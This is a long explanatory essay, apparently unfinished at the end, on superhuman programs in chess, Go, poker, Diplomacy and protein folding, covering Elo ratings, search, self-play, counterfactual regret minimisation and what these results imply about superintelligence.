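# What superhuman programs in chess, Go, poker, Diplomacy and protein folding show about superintelligence

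## What does it mean for a machine to be superhuman at one task?

Since the 1990s computer programs have overtaken the best human players of chess, Go and poker. Another program has reached a strong human level at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, and DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists once had to work out in the laboratory. People who argue about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) constantly cite these cases, usually calling them all "superhuman". That word covers several different achievements, and the tasks differ considerably in what success requires.

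### The five tasks

In chess, two players each try to trap the other's king. A win earns one point and a draw half a point. In Go, the players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Neither game involves chance, and both players see the whole position.

Poker adds hidden cards and chance. A weak player can beat a strong one over an evening, so the measure of skill is the average amount won per hand over many thousands of hands. In Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power from the years before the First World War. They bargain in private, write secret orders and reveal them at the same time. A player wins outright by holding 18 of the map's 34 supply centres, though many games end in a draw among several surviving players.

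A protein is a chain of small molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Protein structure prediction is the task of predicting that shape from the order of the amino acids. The task has no opponent, so a prediction is judged by how closely its atom positions match those measured in the laboratory.

### Task superiority, narrow systems and superintelligence

A program has *task superiority* when it performs one defined task better than the best people do. This does not show how well it performs other tasks. A *narrow system* is one built or trained for a single task or a small family of tasks. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay arguing against building more general systems, gives chess programs and AlphaFold as examples.

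A special-purpose algorithm on a fast processor turned out to be enough for grandmaster-level chess. Experts in the late 1950s had expected a successful chess machine to reach the core of human intellect, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) recalls in *Superintelligence*. Grandmaster play seemed to require abstract concepts, flexible plans and perhaps a model of the opponent's thinking. But the program that plays at this level, in Bostrom's words, "plays chess; it can do no other." The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make the same point with a self-driving car, which could not produce a legal move if someone held a chessboard up to its cameras.

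Some programs are narrower than others. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played only chess. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by the same method.

Bostrom reserves the word *superintelligence* for an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters. This requires both a wide margin over humans and near-total breadth. His example of something that does not qualify is Fritz, a program that plays chess far better than people do but is good at nothing else. Being superhuman at one task can meet the condition on margin for that task, but not the condition on breadth.

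Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, note that Bostrom also allows for "domain-specific" superintelligences, and they count Deep Blue and AlphaZero among them. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) instead uses "savant" for a system that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains, and argues that the phrase "narrow superintelligence" corrupts the original definition. The objection seems right, because calling Deep Blue a superintelligence at the outset does not help settle whether systems like it point toward superintelligence. The paper's examples of savants are a protein-folding predictor and a pocket calculator, and the calculator shows that a superhuman result on one task need not imply much.

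One technique that recurs in the game programs is *search*, which means working through possible future moves before choosing one. With thirty legal moves at every turn, looking two moves ahead means considering 900 sequences, and looking four ahead means 810,000. No computer can search this way from the opening position of chess to the end of the game, so a program has to stop somewhere and estimate which player has the better position.

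*Self-play* means training a program on games against copies of itself. Gerry Tesauro's TD-Gammon reached championship level at backgammon this way in 1992. AlphaZero went further, starting with the rules and no human games. According to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), it could easily beat Stockfish, then the leading chess program, after less than 24 hours of training on many processors.

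### Measuring the margin

Chess players measure strength by *Elo rating*, a scale that the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised. Only differences between ratings matter. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where "expected score" means the probability of winning plus half the probability of drawing. Equal players have D = 0 and an expected score of 0.5. For a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, and 1/1.1 comes to 0.91. For a gap of 800 points, 10^(−2) is 0.01, and 1/1.01 comes to 0.99. Each additional 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' scores by ten, so the stronger player outscores the weaker by 10 to 1 at the smaller gap and 100 to 1 at the larger.

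The formula does not determine how the score divides into wins and draws. A player who scores 91 points in 100 games may have won 91 and lost 9, or won 82, drawn 18 and lost none.

Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882 is the highest rating any person has reached under the World Chess Federation's system. The strongest programs are rated around 3700. Taken at face value, that gap of roughly 800 points means a person at Carlsen's peak would expect to score about one point in a hundred games against them. But ratings are comparable only among players in the same pool, and top programs now play almost entirely against each other. Statistical tests have also found that weaker players win more often than Elo's original model predicts. Neither problem puts the programs' lead in doubt, but both make the expected score a rough estimate.

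Nor does an Elo rating show how far a player is from perfection. It compares players with other players.

### Four meanings of "superhuman"

The least demanding meaning is beating the best person. Deep Blue did this in 1997, but only by 3.5 points to 2.5, a margin that *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* rightly calls narrow. It won two games, lost one and drew three. Under the Elo formula, a score of 58 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 58 rating points, and six games are far too few to establish even that. In games with dice or cards, a single victory is even weaker evidence of superiority. Bostrom lists a backgammon program, BKG, that defeated the world champion in an exhibition match in 1979, but its author, Hans Berliner, later attributed the win to lucky rolls.

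Some classifications therefore set a higher bar. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the "Levels of AGI" scale of Morris and colleagues, which grades Deep Blue only as "virtuoso", meaning at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, gets the same grade. The scale reserves "superhuman" for systems that outperform everyone, a grade it gives to AlphaZero, Stockfish and AlphaFold. Chess, Go and poker programs have all beaten the best people, though in poker this means winning on average over many hands.

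A program can be superhuman without beating every person every time. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, separates "strongly superhuman" performance, which is better than all people by a significant margin, from "weakly superhuman" performance, which is better than all people most of the time and most people all of the time. Chess comes closest to the stronger standard. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* imagines all the world's grandmasters conferring over one move a day against AlphaZero, and proposes a bet that the program would win a hundred games before they won one. Nobody has run the experiment, but the Elo gap makes the bet look reasonable. Go programs don't win every time, since amateurs have beaten very strong ones by steering them into positions that they misjudge. No poker player could win every time, because the cards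 sometimes decide the hand.

*Playing perfectly* means that no other way of playing would do better. A machine can play perfectly without being better than people, or be better than people without playing perfectly. An attentive child can play perfect noughts and crosses, so a perfect machine has no advantage over her. Arbital's entry notes that even a superintelligence could not win that game against competent play. In checkers, perfect play is beyond human reach. Jonathan Schaeffer's team completed a solution in 2007, using search and a database of 39 trillion endgame positions, and established that the game is a draw when neither side errs.

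Nobody has solved chess or Go, and superhuman chess programs still make mistakes that a person can see. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives a position in which White has extra pieces that can accomplish nothing. A human player recognises the draw at once, but Stockfish evaluates the position as clearly winning for White. The one near-perfect case in poker is a two-player form with fixed bet sizes, for which researchers in 2015 computed a strategy very close to an *equilibrium strategy*, one that no opponent can beat on average. Such a strategy guards against losing, but it does not necessarily win the most money from weak players.

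The remaining meaning is *doing what no person could do at all*, as in protein folding. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, counts AlphaFold as superhuman because it predicts structures from amino-acid sequences more accurately than the most capable scientists. This is true, but the comparison is odd because no scientist works out the positions of thousands of atoms just by looking at a sequence. Scientists find structures by experiment, often over months or years, or use other programs. It therefore makes more sense to compare AlphaFold with those experiments and earlier software. Its lead over unaided people resembles a computer's lead at arithmetic. Chess, Go and poker are different because people can play them unaided, and the machines are superhuman in playing them better.

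Cicero, the Diplomacy program that Meta's researchers presented in 2022, played the full game, including negotiation, at a strong human level but not a superhuman one. It is also less clear what superhuman play would mean in Diplomacy than in chess. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) observes that people now widely accept the word "superhuman" for chess engines, but that its meaning is uncertain in games that are not zero-sum, where one player's gain need not be another's loss. The paper suggests that a superhuman player of such games should also do reasonably well among people of many different types. In Diplomacy, any two players can gain together at the expense of a third, so a player's results depend heavily on whom the others trust.

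### Previews or exceptions

People who expect superintelligence treat these systems as previews of it. The systems alone don't show that it is coming, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* adds two premises: that AI systems are becoming more general, and that there is no principled reason for their progress to stop at the level of the most capable people. Bostrom speculates that, because a surprisingly simple algorithm was enough to play chess well, one might also be enough for general reasoning. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold the opposing *normal-technology view*. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and can remain under human control. They consider the games exceptions because few real-world tasks resemble chess.

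Which interpretation is better depends partly on how secure the program's advantage is and how people adapt to it, and a match result does not settle either question. A program expected to score 99 points in a hundred ordinary games may still lose to an opponent who has found its blind spot. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, takes comfort from chess, where players have lived with stronger machines for decades, but whether this comfort is justified depends on what those players do now and whether people in other occupations could do the same.

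The case for treating these programs as previews of superintelligence is strongest if their advantage *transfers*, so that skill learned on one task improves performance on another, or *compounds*, so that it speeds up its own further growth. A program that improves through self-play does something like compounding within its game, until the gains run out. Whether anything carried over to building better AI is a separate question. Power, meaning how far a system can change its environment, also matters. A chess program rated 3700 has great control over a chess position, but it can't affect anything outside the game unless people connect it to something else.

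## Where does the machine's advantage in chess and Go come from?

A chess or Go program has to look ahead and judge the unfinished positions where its search stops. Deep Blue searched an enormous number of positions and judged them by rules that people had written. AlphaGo and AlphaZero examined far fewer positions and learned to judge them mostly through practice. Computers are fast at almost everything, so an advantage that came from speed alone ought to appear in many other fields, while one that came from practice should appear only where a machine can practise in the same way.

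### How Deep Blue chose a move

IBM fitted Deep Blue with 480 custom chess chips. Hsu, who designed the chips, reports in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that each could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second.

In the opening, Deep Blue played from a library of moves that grandmasters had helped to prepare. Once a game left the library, the machine generated its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on, building a tree of positions. It scored the position at the end of each branch with an *evaluation function*, a weighted sum of the position's features. Extra pieces raised the score and an exposed king lowered it, and other features included pawn structure and trapped pieces. The designers set out to include every feature they could find in chess books, plus features that addressed the known weaknesses of computer players.

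A good score at the end of a branch is useless if the opponent would never go down that branch. The program therefore works backwards from the ends of the branches, using a method called *minimax*. It assumes that the opponent will choose the move that is worst for the program, and that the program will choose the best move for itself on its own turns.

*Alpha-beta search* gives the same answer as minimax with much less computation. Suppose the program has found that move A scores +1 against the best reply. It then turns to move B, and the first reply it tries leads to −2. The opponent can choose that reply, so B is worth at most −2, and the program can reject B without examining any other replies.

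Alpha-beta search greatly reduces the number of lines a chess program has to examine. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), DeepMind's first paper on AlphaGo, puts the number of legal moves in a typical chess position at about 35. Looking eight turns ahead then means about 2.3 trillion lines of play, which would take three hours at 200 million positions a second. If the program tries the best moves first, alpha-beta search needs only about 3 million, which takes a small fraction of a second. No program orders its moves perfectly, so chess programmers put a good deal of effort into improving the program's guesses about which moves to try first. These programs also look further along forcing lines, such as a series of checks, and play out any pending captures before evaluating a position.

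### How AlphaGo and its successors learned to judge

This recipe did not work for Go. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, and a game lasts about 150 turns, compared with 80 in a chess game. The larger obstacle was that nobody had managed to write a good evaluation function for Go.

AlphaGo replaced the written function with neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable weights. Its *policy network* gives each legal move in a position a probability. Its *value network* estimates who will win from a position. DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict human moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server, and it picked the human's move 57 per cent of the time. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training reinforced the moves that led to wins. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80 per cent of their games.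 DeepMind then had the improved copy play itself, took one position from each of 30 million games, and trained the value network to predict the winners.

The network trained to imitate people was better at suggesting moves for the search than the stronger network that had learned to beat it. Silver and colleagues presume that human games helped because people choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas training to win concentrates on a single best one.

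AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, used no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that gives both move probabilities, p, and an estimate of the result, v. Its weights start out random, and training repeats a loop:

1. At each turn the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, guided by the current network. The search produces its own set of move probabilities, π, according to how often it explored each move.
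2. The program picks a move using π and continues until the game ends with a result, z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
3. Training adjusts the network's weights so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.
4. The adjusted network guides the search in later games, provided that it beats the previous best network in more than 55 per cent of 400 test games.

The quantity that training reduces is

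loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term is the error in predicting the winner, and the sum over moves a is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. The loop works because a search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. The network learns to guess what the search would have found, and a search that starts from better guesses finds better moves again. Meanwhile the real results of games keep the estimates honest.

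DeepMind trained a second network of the same design on expert games to see what human examples would have added. This network predicted professional moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's, but it played worse, and the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting training.

AlphaZero applied the same loop to chess and shogi as well as Go, with a few changes. It allowed for draws and dropped the test games between old and new networks. It also stopped using rotations and reflections of the board, which preserve a position's meaning in Go but not in chess. Each game still needed its own network, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi or chess cannot play Go well.

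### Choosing between two moves

AlphaGo Zero's search, a form of *Monte Carlo tree search*, grows its tree one position at a time. Each simulation starts from the current board and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates. The program then adds that estimate to the running average for every move along the path. At each step it follows the move a with the highest total of

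Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value of the positions that simulations have reached through the move, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P(a) is the probability that the network initially gave the move, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries across all moves, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Everything after the plus sign is an exploration bonus. It is large for a move that the network gave a high probability or that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the search tries the move more often.

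An invented position has two legal moves, and c is 1. After 100 simulations, the search has tried move A 90 times, with an average value of 0.10, and move B 10 times, with an average value of 0.05. The network gave A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2.

- Move A: 0.10 + 0.8 × 10 / 91 = 0.10 + 0.088 = 0.188
- Move B: 0.05 + 0.2 × 10 / 11 = 0.05 + 0.182 = 0.232

The next simulation goes to B, although B has the lower average and the network rated it lower. Suppose the simulation finds a bad position for the player, worth −0.60. B's average drops to about −0.01, its total falls to roughly 0.16, and the search returns to A. If the simulation had found a position worth +0.60, B's average would have doubled to 0.10 and the search would have tried B again. The search can therefore still find a good move that the network underrated, though it takes longer. When time runs out in a match, the program plays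 the move with the most visits, because a high average from a handful of visits could be a fluke.

Averaging also suits a learned evaluation because it lets errors partly cancel. A neural network can be badly wrong about an occasional position, and minimax tends to carry the largest errors up the tree because it always picks the extreme score. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the first AlphaZero paper, gives this as a reason AlphaZero succeeded in chess, where earlier programs with neural networks had lost to faster ones with handwritten evaluations.

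### Today's Stockfish

Stockfish, a free program maintained by volunteers, followed the same general design as Deep Blue until 2020. That year it added a small neural network of a type called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), which the programmer Yu Nasu had invented for shogi. Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search, but the network now scores the positions at the ends of the branches.

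Stockfish can update its neural network quickly because most chess moves change few of the inputs. When a knight moves, Stockfish subtracts the knight's contribution on its old square from the network's large first layer and adds its contribution on the new one, instead of recalculating the whole layer. The remaining layers are tiny. The network is slower than a handwritten evaluation but far faster than AlphaZero's network, and it runs on an ordinary processor. In 2023 the developers removed what was left of the handwritten evaluation.

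In 2017, AlphaZero's general learning beat alpha-beta programs with their chess-specific rules, as *Learning to Play* describes. Alpha-beta search has since returned to the top of computer chess by adopting learned evaluation. On rating lists, Stockfish 8, the version AlphaZero beat, is at about 3,380, and Stockfish 17, from 2024, is at about 3,640. That gain is much larger than AlphaZero's winning margin.

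### The matches

Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in their 1997 match, losing the first game, winning the second and sixth, and drawing the other three. IBM's team could adjust the program between games, Kasparov had no recent games of the machine to study, and IBM declined a rematch. With half the games drawn, the standard error on a six-game score is about 14 percentage points, so two equal players could easily have produced this result. Later programs did much more than this match to establish that computers were better at chess.

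AlphaGo and Lee Sedol played five games without handicap in March 2016. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), DeepMind's running account of the match, says each player had two hours, then three countdown periods of 60 seconds, and the player who moved second received 7.5 points in compensation. AlphaGo won the first three games. Lee won the fourth after he found a brilliant 78th move and AlphaGo answered with a mistake. AlphaGo won the fifth, which was close until the end and lasted 280 moves, making the final score 4–1.

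Five games is also a small sample. Better evidence came in January 2017, when a later version, AlphaGo Master, beat top professionals 60–0 in online games, most of which were fast.

AlphaGo Zero's results are against other programs. After three days of training, it played 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee, with two hours a side as in the Seoul match, and won all 100. It ran on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's AI chips, while its opponent used 48. A larger version, trained for 40 days, then beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Because Master had beaten professionals, we can infer that Zero is superhuman in ordinary games. An opponent with an unusual style might still beat it, as people have since done against other very strong Go programs.

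AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none in its first match against Stockfish, in 2017. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the conditions strange. Each side had a fixed one minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't use its routines for spending extra time on critical moves. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads but had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed, far too little for that many threads. It was also a year-old version and had no opening library. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions.

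DeepMind's second paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, December 2018), answered most of these complaints. It reports a 1,000-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, with three hours a side plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the computer chess championship it had won in 2016. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also won matches by wide margins against the newest development version of Stockfish and against a variant with a strong opening library.

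Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72 to 84 per cent. AlphaZero's score fell from 64 to 57 per cent, and its implied lead fell from about 100 rating points to about 50. Deep Blue's score against Kasparov implied roughly the same lead, but AlphaZero's score comes from 1,000 games, so its standard error is only about 0.6 of a percentage point and the lead was clearly not due to chance. The remaining criticism concerns hardware. The two programs were built for different kinds of chip, which no setting can make exactly equal. DeepMind also ran every match itself and never released the program.

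### Why the ratings do not line up

The gap of roughly 800 points between the strongest chess programs and Magnus Carlsen's peak is only approximate, because people and programs have separate rating pools. The World Chess Federation calculates its ratings from games between people, mostly slow ones. The operators of computer rating lists use games between programs, on fixed hardware and often from preset openings. The Elo formula uses only differences between ratings, so each operator has to choose a starting level for the list. Adding 100 points to every program's rating would leave predictions within the list unchanged but widen the gap with Carlsen by 100 points. Only regular games between people and programs could establish the true gap.

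Draws also distort the comparison. When two very strong programs draw most of their games, both score near 50 per cent and their ratings stay close, even if one almost never loses. Silver and colleagues note that this compresses the chess rating scale relative to those of shogi and Go.

For that reason, a rating gap in Go does not mean the same thing as an equal gap in chess. The blog post *Truth from Zero* (2017) points out that AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 was more than 1,500 points above that of the best human players, and treats the Go result as a greater achievement than the score against Stockfish. That may well be right, but DeepMind measured the rating in a tournament among programs, with five seconds per move, and a 1,500-point gap has to be extrapolated a long way from games between opponents of similar strength.

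### Is the advantage only speed?

According to Schaeffer's *A Gamut of Games* (2001), Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and a human player examines two. The later programs examine far fewer positions a second than Deep Blue did.

| Player | Positions per second | Where the judgement came from |
|---|---|---|
| A person | about 2 | study and experience |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 200 million | written by people |
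| Stockfish, 2018 match | 60 million | written by people |
| AlphaZero at chess, 2018 match | 60,000 | self-play |
| AlphaGo Zero, training games | about 4,000 | self-play |

Deep Blue had a speed advantage of a hundred million to one over Kasparov, yet he still won a game and lost the six-game match by only one point, so speed alone did not decide the games. Hsu called speed important but "secondary", and the designers gave priority to fitting the whole evaluation onto one chip.

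AlphaZero provides a more direct test, because it beat Stockfish while examining a thousandth as many positions. It still won when DeepMind cut its thinking time to a tenth of Stockfish's, so that it examined about one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's. Similarly, the original AlphaGo's policy network, playing its first choice with no search, won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a Go program of good amateur strength that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

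AlphaZero examined fewer positions than Stockfish but did far more computing on each, so it did not necessarily use less computing overall. Its four chips could together perform up to about 370 trillion simple operations a second, which allows some six billion for each position it examined. A handwritten evaluation, such as the one Stockfish used, needs only a minute fraction of that.

AlphaGo Zero's learned judgement was not superhuman by itself. In DeepMind's rating tournament, its raw network, playing without search, was rated 3,055, a little below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. By the figures in *Truth from Zero*, the best human players were rated somewhat under 3,700, so the network would have won perhaps three games in a hundred against them. That is still remarkable for a player that never looks ahead. Adding search, which let the program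 read thousands of continuations, raised the rating by 2,130 points. In Go, the program surpassed people only when it combined learned judgement with search.

Speed also mattered earlier, during training. For the 2017 paper, AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. Much of the network's judgement comes from this fast practice, so judgement and speed are not competing explanations for the machine's advantage.

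Newman (2025), in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, reaches a similar view by comparing chess with arithmetic. A cheap phone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime. Chess programs have a much smaller lead over people. Newman's explanation is that chess depends partly on recognising complex patterns, which human brains do fairly well, and partly on exploring thousands of lines, which they do badly. This seems right, but Newman goes too far in saying that computers needed neural networks before they could truly outclass people at chess. Stockfish 8 had a handwritten evaluation and a rating some 500 points above Carlsen's peak. Even if the engine and human rating scales differ by a hundred points or more, fast search with a handwritten evaluation was enough to leave every human player far behind in chess, though it was never enough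 in Go.

### What made these games tractable

Both methods rely on exact rules. For any move in chess or Go, a program can calculate precisely which position follows, so the positions it reaches in its search are the same ones those moves would produce on a real board. Even AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described as learning without human knowledge, was given the complete rules, according to DeepMind's paper. It used them to generate legal moves, simulate continuations, recognise the end of a game and score it.

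Self-play also requires a program to be able to play many games quickly and lose them without harm. AlphaZero finished more than 1,300 games of chess a second in training, on 5,000 chips, and the worst a terrible move could do was lose a game. Deep Blue did not need this kind of practice, because people had already done the learning and written down the results.

The result also has to be clear, since adjusting the network always depends on knowing who won. Chess provides a clear result directly. Go nearly does, but under the usual human rules the score is not well defined if play stops while borders between territories are still open, and people settle such cases by agreement. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero under the stricter Tromp–Taylor scoring rules, which give a definite winner for any final position.

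Other helpful features turned out to be unnecessary. Go suits the type of network DeepMind used because local patterns of stones mean much the same anywhere on the board. Chess suits it less well, because pawns move in only one direction and queens can cross the board in a single move, but AlphaZero still learned chess. In Go, it won 61 per cent of its games against AlphaGo Zero without using the board's symmetries.

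A copy of the program must also be a suitable opponent. In a two-player zero-sum game, a copy will try to exploit every weakness it can find, and a program that withstands this is unlikely to lose to most other opponents. It also matters that both sides can see the whole board, because the search has to start from a known position. Silver and colleagues accordingly describe their approach as most directly applicable to zero-sum games of perfect information. Poker is zero-sum, but each player's cards are hidden from the others, so a program cannot simply search forward from the position on the table.

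## What does superhuman poker play achieve, and what does it leave out?

In poker, unlike in chess, the value of a move depends on what the player would have done in other situations, because her opponent sees her bet but not her cards. If she bets heavily only with her best cards, everyone will soon fold when she does, so she has to bet heavily with some worthless ones too. How often she does so affects what her strong hands earn. The computer scientists Brown and Sandholm (2017), whose program Libratus beat four professionals that year, give the general rule in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that the value of an action depends on how often the player would take it. A poker program therefore needs a plan for every hand it could hold, not just the one it has.

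### One bet

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and one player can either make a final bet of 100 or check. Her hand is equally likely to be a sure winner or a sure loser, and she knows which. If she checks, the better hand takes the pot. If she bets, her opponent can call or fold.

At equilibrium, the bettor bets every winning hand and half of the losing ones, so one bet in three is a bluff. The opponent calls half the time. Neither can gain by changing:

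- A call risks 100 to win 200, the pot plus the bet. It wins one time in three, so it earns 1/3 × 200 − 2/3 × 100 = 0, the same as folding.
- A bluff wins 100 when the opponent folds and loses 100 when he calls. With calls half the time it earns 0, the same as giving up.

If the opponent always folds, the bettor collects 100 from every bet. If he always calls, she earns 2/3 × 200 − 1/3 × 100, which is also 100. Equilibrium play is safe in the sense that nothing he does can reduce her earnings. But it doesn't exploit his mistakes either. Always calling is a blunder against someone who never bluffs, as is always folding to someone who bluffs with everything, yet the equilibrium bettor earns the same from both.

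The table gives the bettor's average per hand dealt, including the hands she checks.

| Bettor's plan | Opponent always calls | Opponent always folds |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 75 | 75 |
| Never bluff | 100 | 50 |
| Bet every hand | 50 | 100 |

A bettor who tries to exploit an opponent's habit gains 25 chips a hand over equilibrium play if the guess about the habit is right, but loses 25 if it is wrong or the opponent catches on.

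Equilibrium play does profit from other mistakes. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *frequency mistakes*, which mix reasonable actions in the wrong proportions, from *expected-value mistakes*, which lose money against a perfect opponent. Always calling, in the example, is a frequency mistake. If the opponent instead acted first and made the expected-value mistake of betting 100 with his middling hand, the other player would call with her winners, fold her losers and average 100 instead of 75, without knowing anything about him. Full-scale poker gives players so many chances to make expected-value mistakes that a near-equilibrium strategy wins money from almost anyone.

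### Learning from regret

Real poker is far too complicated to solve by hand. Most strong programs use *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. An action's *regret* is a running total of how much more the program would have earned by taking that action than by following the strategy it used. The program then sets its next strategy by *regret matching*, which means choosing among the actions with positive regret in proportion to their regret. If no action has positive regret, it chooses among all actions with equal probability.

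The one-bet game shows how this works.

1. Both players start at random, so half of all bets are bluffs. Calling earns 50 per bet, folding earns 0, and the opponent's random mixture earns 25. That makes the regret +25 for calling and −25 for folding. CFR multiplies both by the chance that the bettor bets at all, here one half, which gives +12.5 and −12.5.
2. Only calling has positive regret, so the opponent now always calls. Every bluff loses 100, and the bettor's regret for bluffing turns negative. She has also learned to bet all her winners. One bet in three is a bluff in this round, so calling and folding earn the same and the opponent's totals stay where they were.
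3. The bettor stops bluffing. Every call now loses 100, and she bets half of her hands, so the regret for folding rises by 50 to 37.5. Regret for calling is still 12.5. In the next round the opponent will call 12.5 times in 50, or a quarter of the time.

Once he folds that often, bluffing becomes profitable again, and the two strategies keep changing in response to each other. But their averages over all rounds approach the equilibrium, in which one bet in three is a bluff and half of all bets are called. CFR's average strategy provably approaches an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game.

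In a longer game, the algorithm keeps separate regret totals for every decision point. It weights the regrets at each point by the probability that the cards and the other player's choices would lead there, hence the word "counterfactual". Libratus used a sampling version. In each simulated hand, one player tries every action at each of its decisions, while the other plays its current strategy. The algorithm passes the results back up the game tree and changes each action's regret by the difference between its result and the strategy's average. The players then swap roles for the next hand.

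### Searching with hidden cards

In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, all players share five more, and there are four rounds of betting. *No-limit* means a player may bet any number of her chips, and *heads-up* means there are two players. Heads-up no-limit hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, compared with roughly 10^13 in the fixed-bet form that researchers nearly solved in 2015. Brown and Sandholm shrank the game by treating similar bets and similar hands as identical. In the last round, they sorted 2.4 billion possible situations into 1.25 million groups. They then ran CFR on this smaller game to produce a *blueprint*, a complete but coarse strategy.

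The blueprint was not superhuman. When Libratus played from the blueprint alone, it lost to Baby Tartanian8, the previous leading program, by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand), give or take 15. The big blind is a forced bet that serves as the unit of stakes. When Libratus also searched during play, it beat the same program by 63 mbb/hand, give or take 28. As in Go, the strength came from combining prepared judgement with search.

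Chess-style search fails in poker because a position with hidden information has no fixed value. Its value depends on the strategy that led to it, as Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, their paper on the later program Pluribus. For example, in a version of rock-paper-scissors played in turns, the first player chooses in secret and the second then replies. If the first player's program looks one move ahead and assumes a random reply, it values rock, paper and scissors all at zero. It then has no reason not to play rock every time, which loses once the opponent switches to paper.

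Libratus avoided this by solving the hand from the third betting round to its end, treating every possible holding separately. To keep the new strategy consistent with the blueprint, its calculation let the opponent either play on with each holding or take a payment equal to the blueprint's estimate of what that holding was worth. If a strategy gave too much away to some holding, the opponent would choose to play on with it, exposing the weakness. Brown and Sandholm proved that if those estimates are wrong by at most Δ, the new strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best strategy available for that part of the game. *Exploitability* is how much more a strategy loses to a worst-case opponent than exact equilibrium play would.

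When an opponent bet an amount Libratus hadn't planned for, it re-solved the rest of the hand with that bet included. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) describes this method and compares it with rounding the bet to a familiar size. In a small test game, re-solving cut exploitability, a measure of how much a strategy can lose to the best possible opponent, from 1,465 to 119 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

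With six players, solving to the end of the hand would take too long, so Pluribus stops its search early, using a method first developed for two players in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018). At each stopping point, it lets every player choose among four ways of continuing: the blueprint strategy and three versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. A lopsided plan, like always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors, then scores badly because an opponent can switch to a continuation that punishes it. To keep its bluffs in proportion to its bets on strong hands, Pluribus also works out what it would do with every hand it might hold before acting on its real one.

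### The matches

| Match | Human opponents | Hands | Program's average win (mbb/hand) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus, heads-up, January 2017 | four heads-up specialists | 120,000 | 147 | about 40 |
| One Pluribus, five people, 2019 | 13 professionals in rotation | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
| Five copies of Pluribus, one person, 2019 | Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson | 10,000 | 32 | 15 |

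Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002 for Libratus, treating the hands as independent, which implies a standard error of about 40. The organisers reduced the effect of luck by dealing the same cards twice, with the human and machine hands swapped the second time. Libratus beat each of the four specialists individually. They were playing for shares of a $200,000 prize pool, which gave them an incentive to play well.

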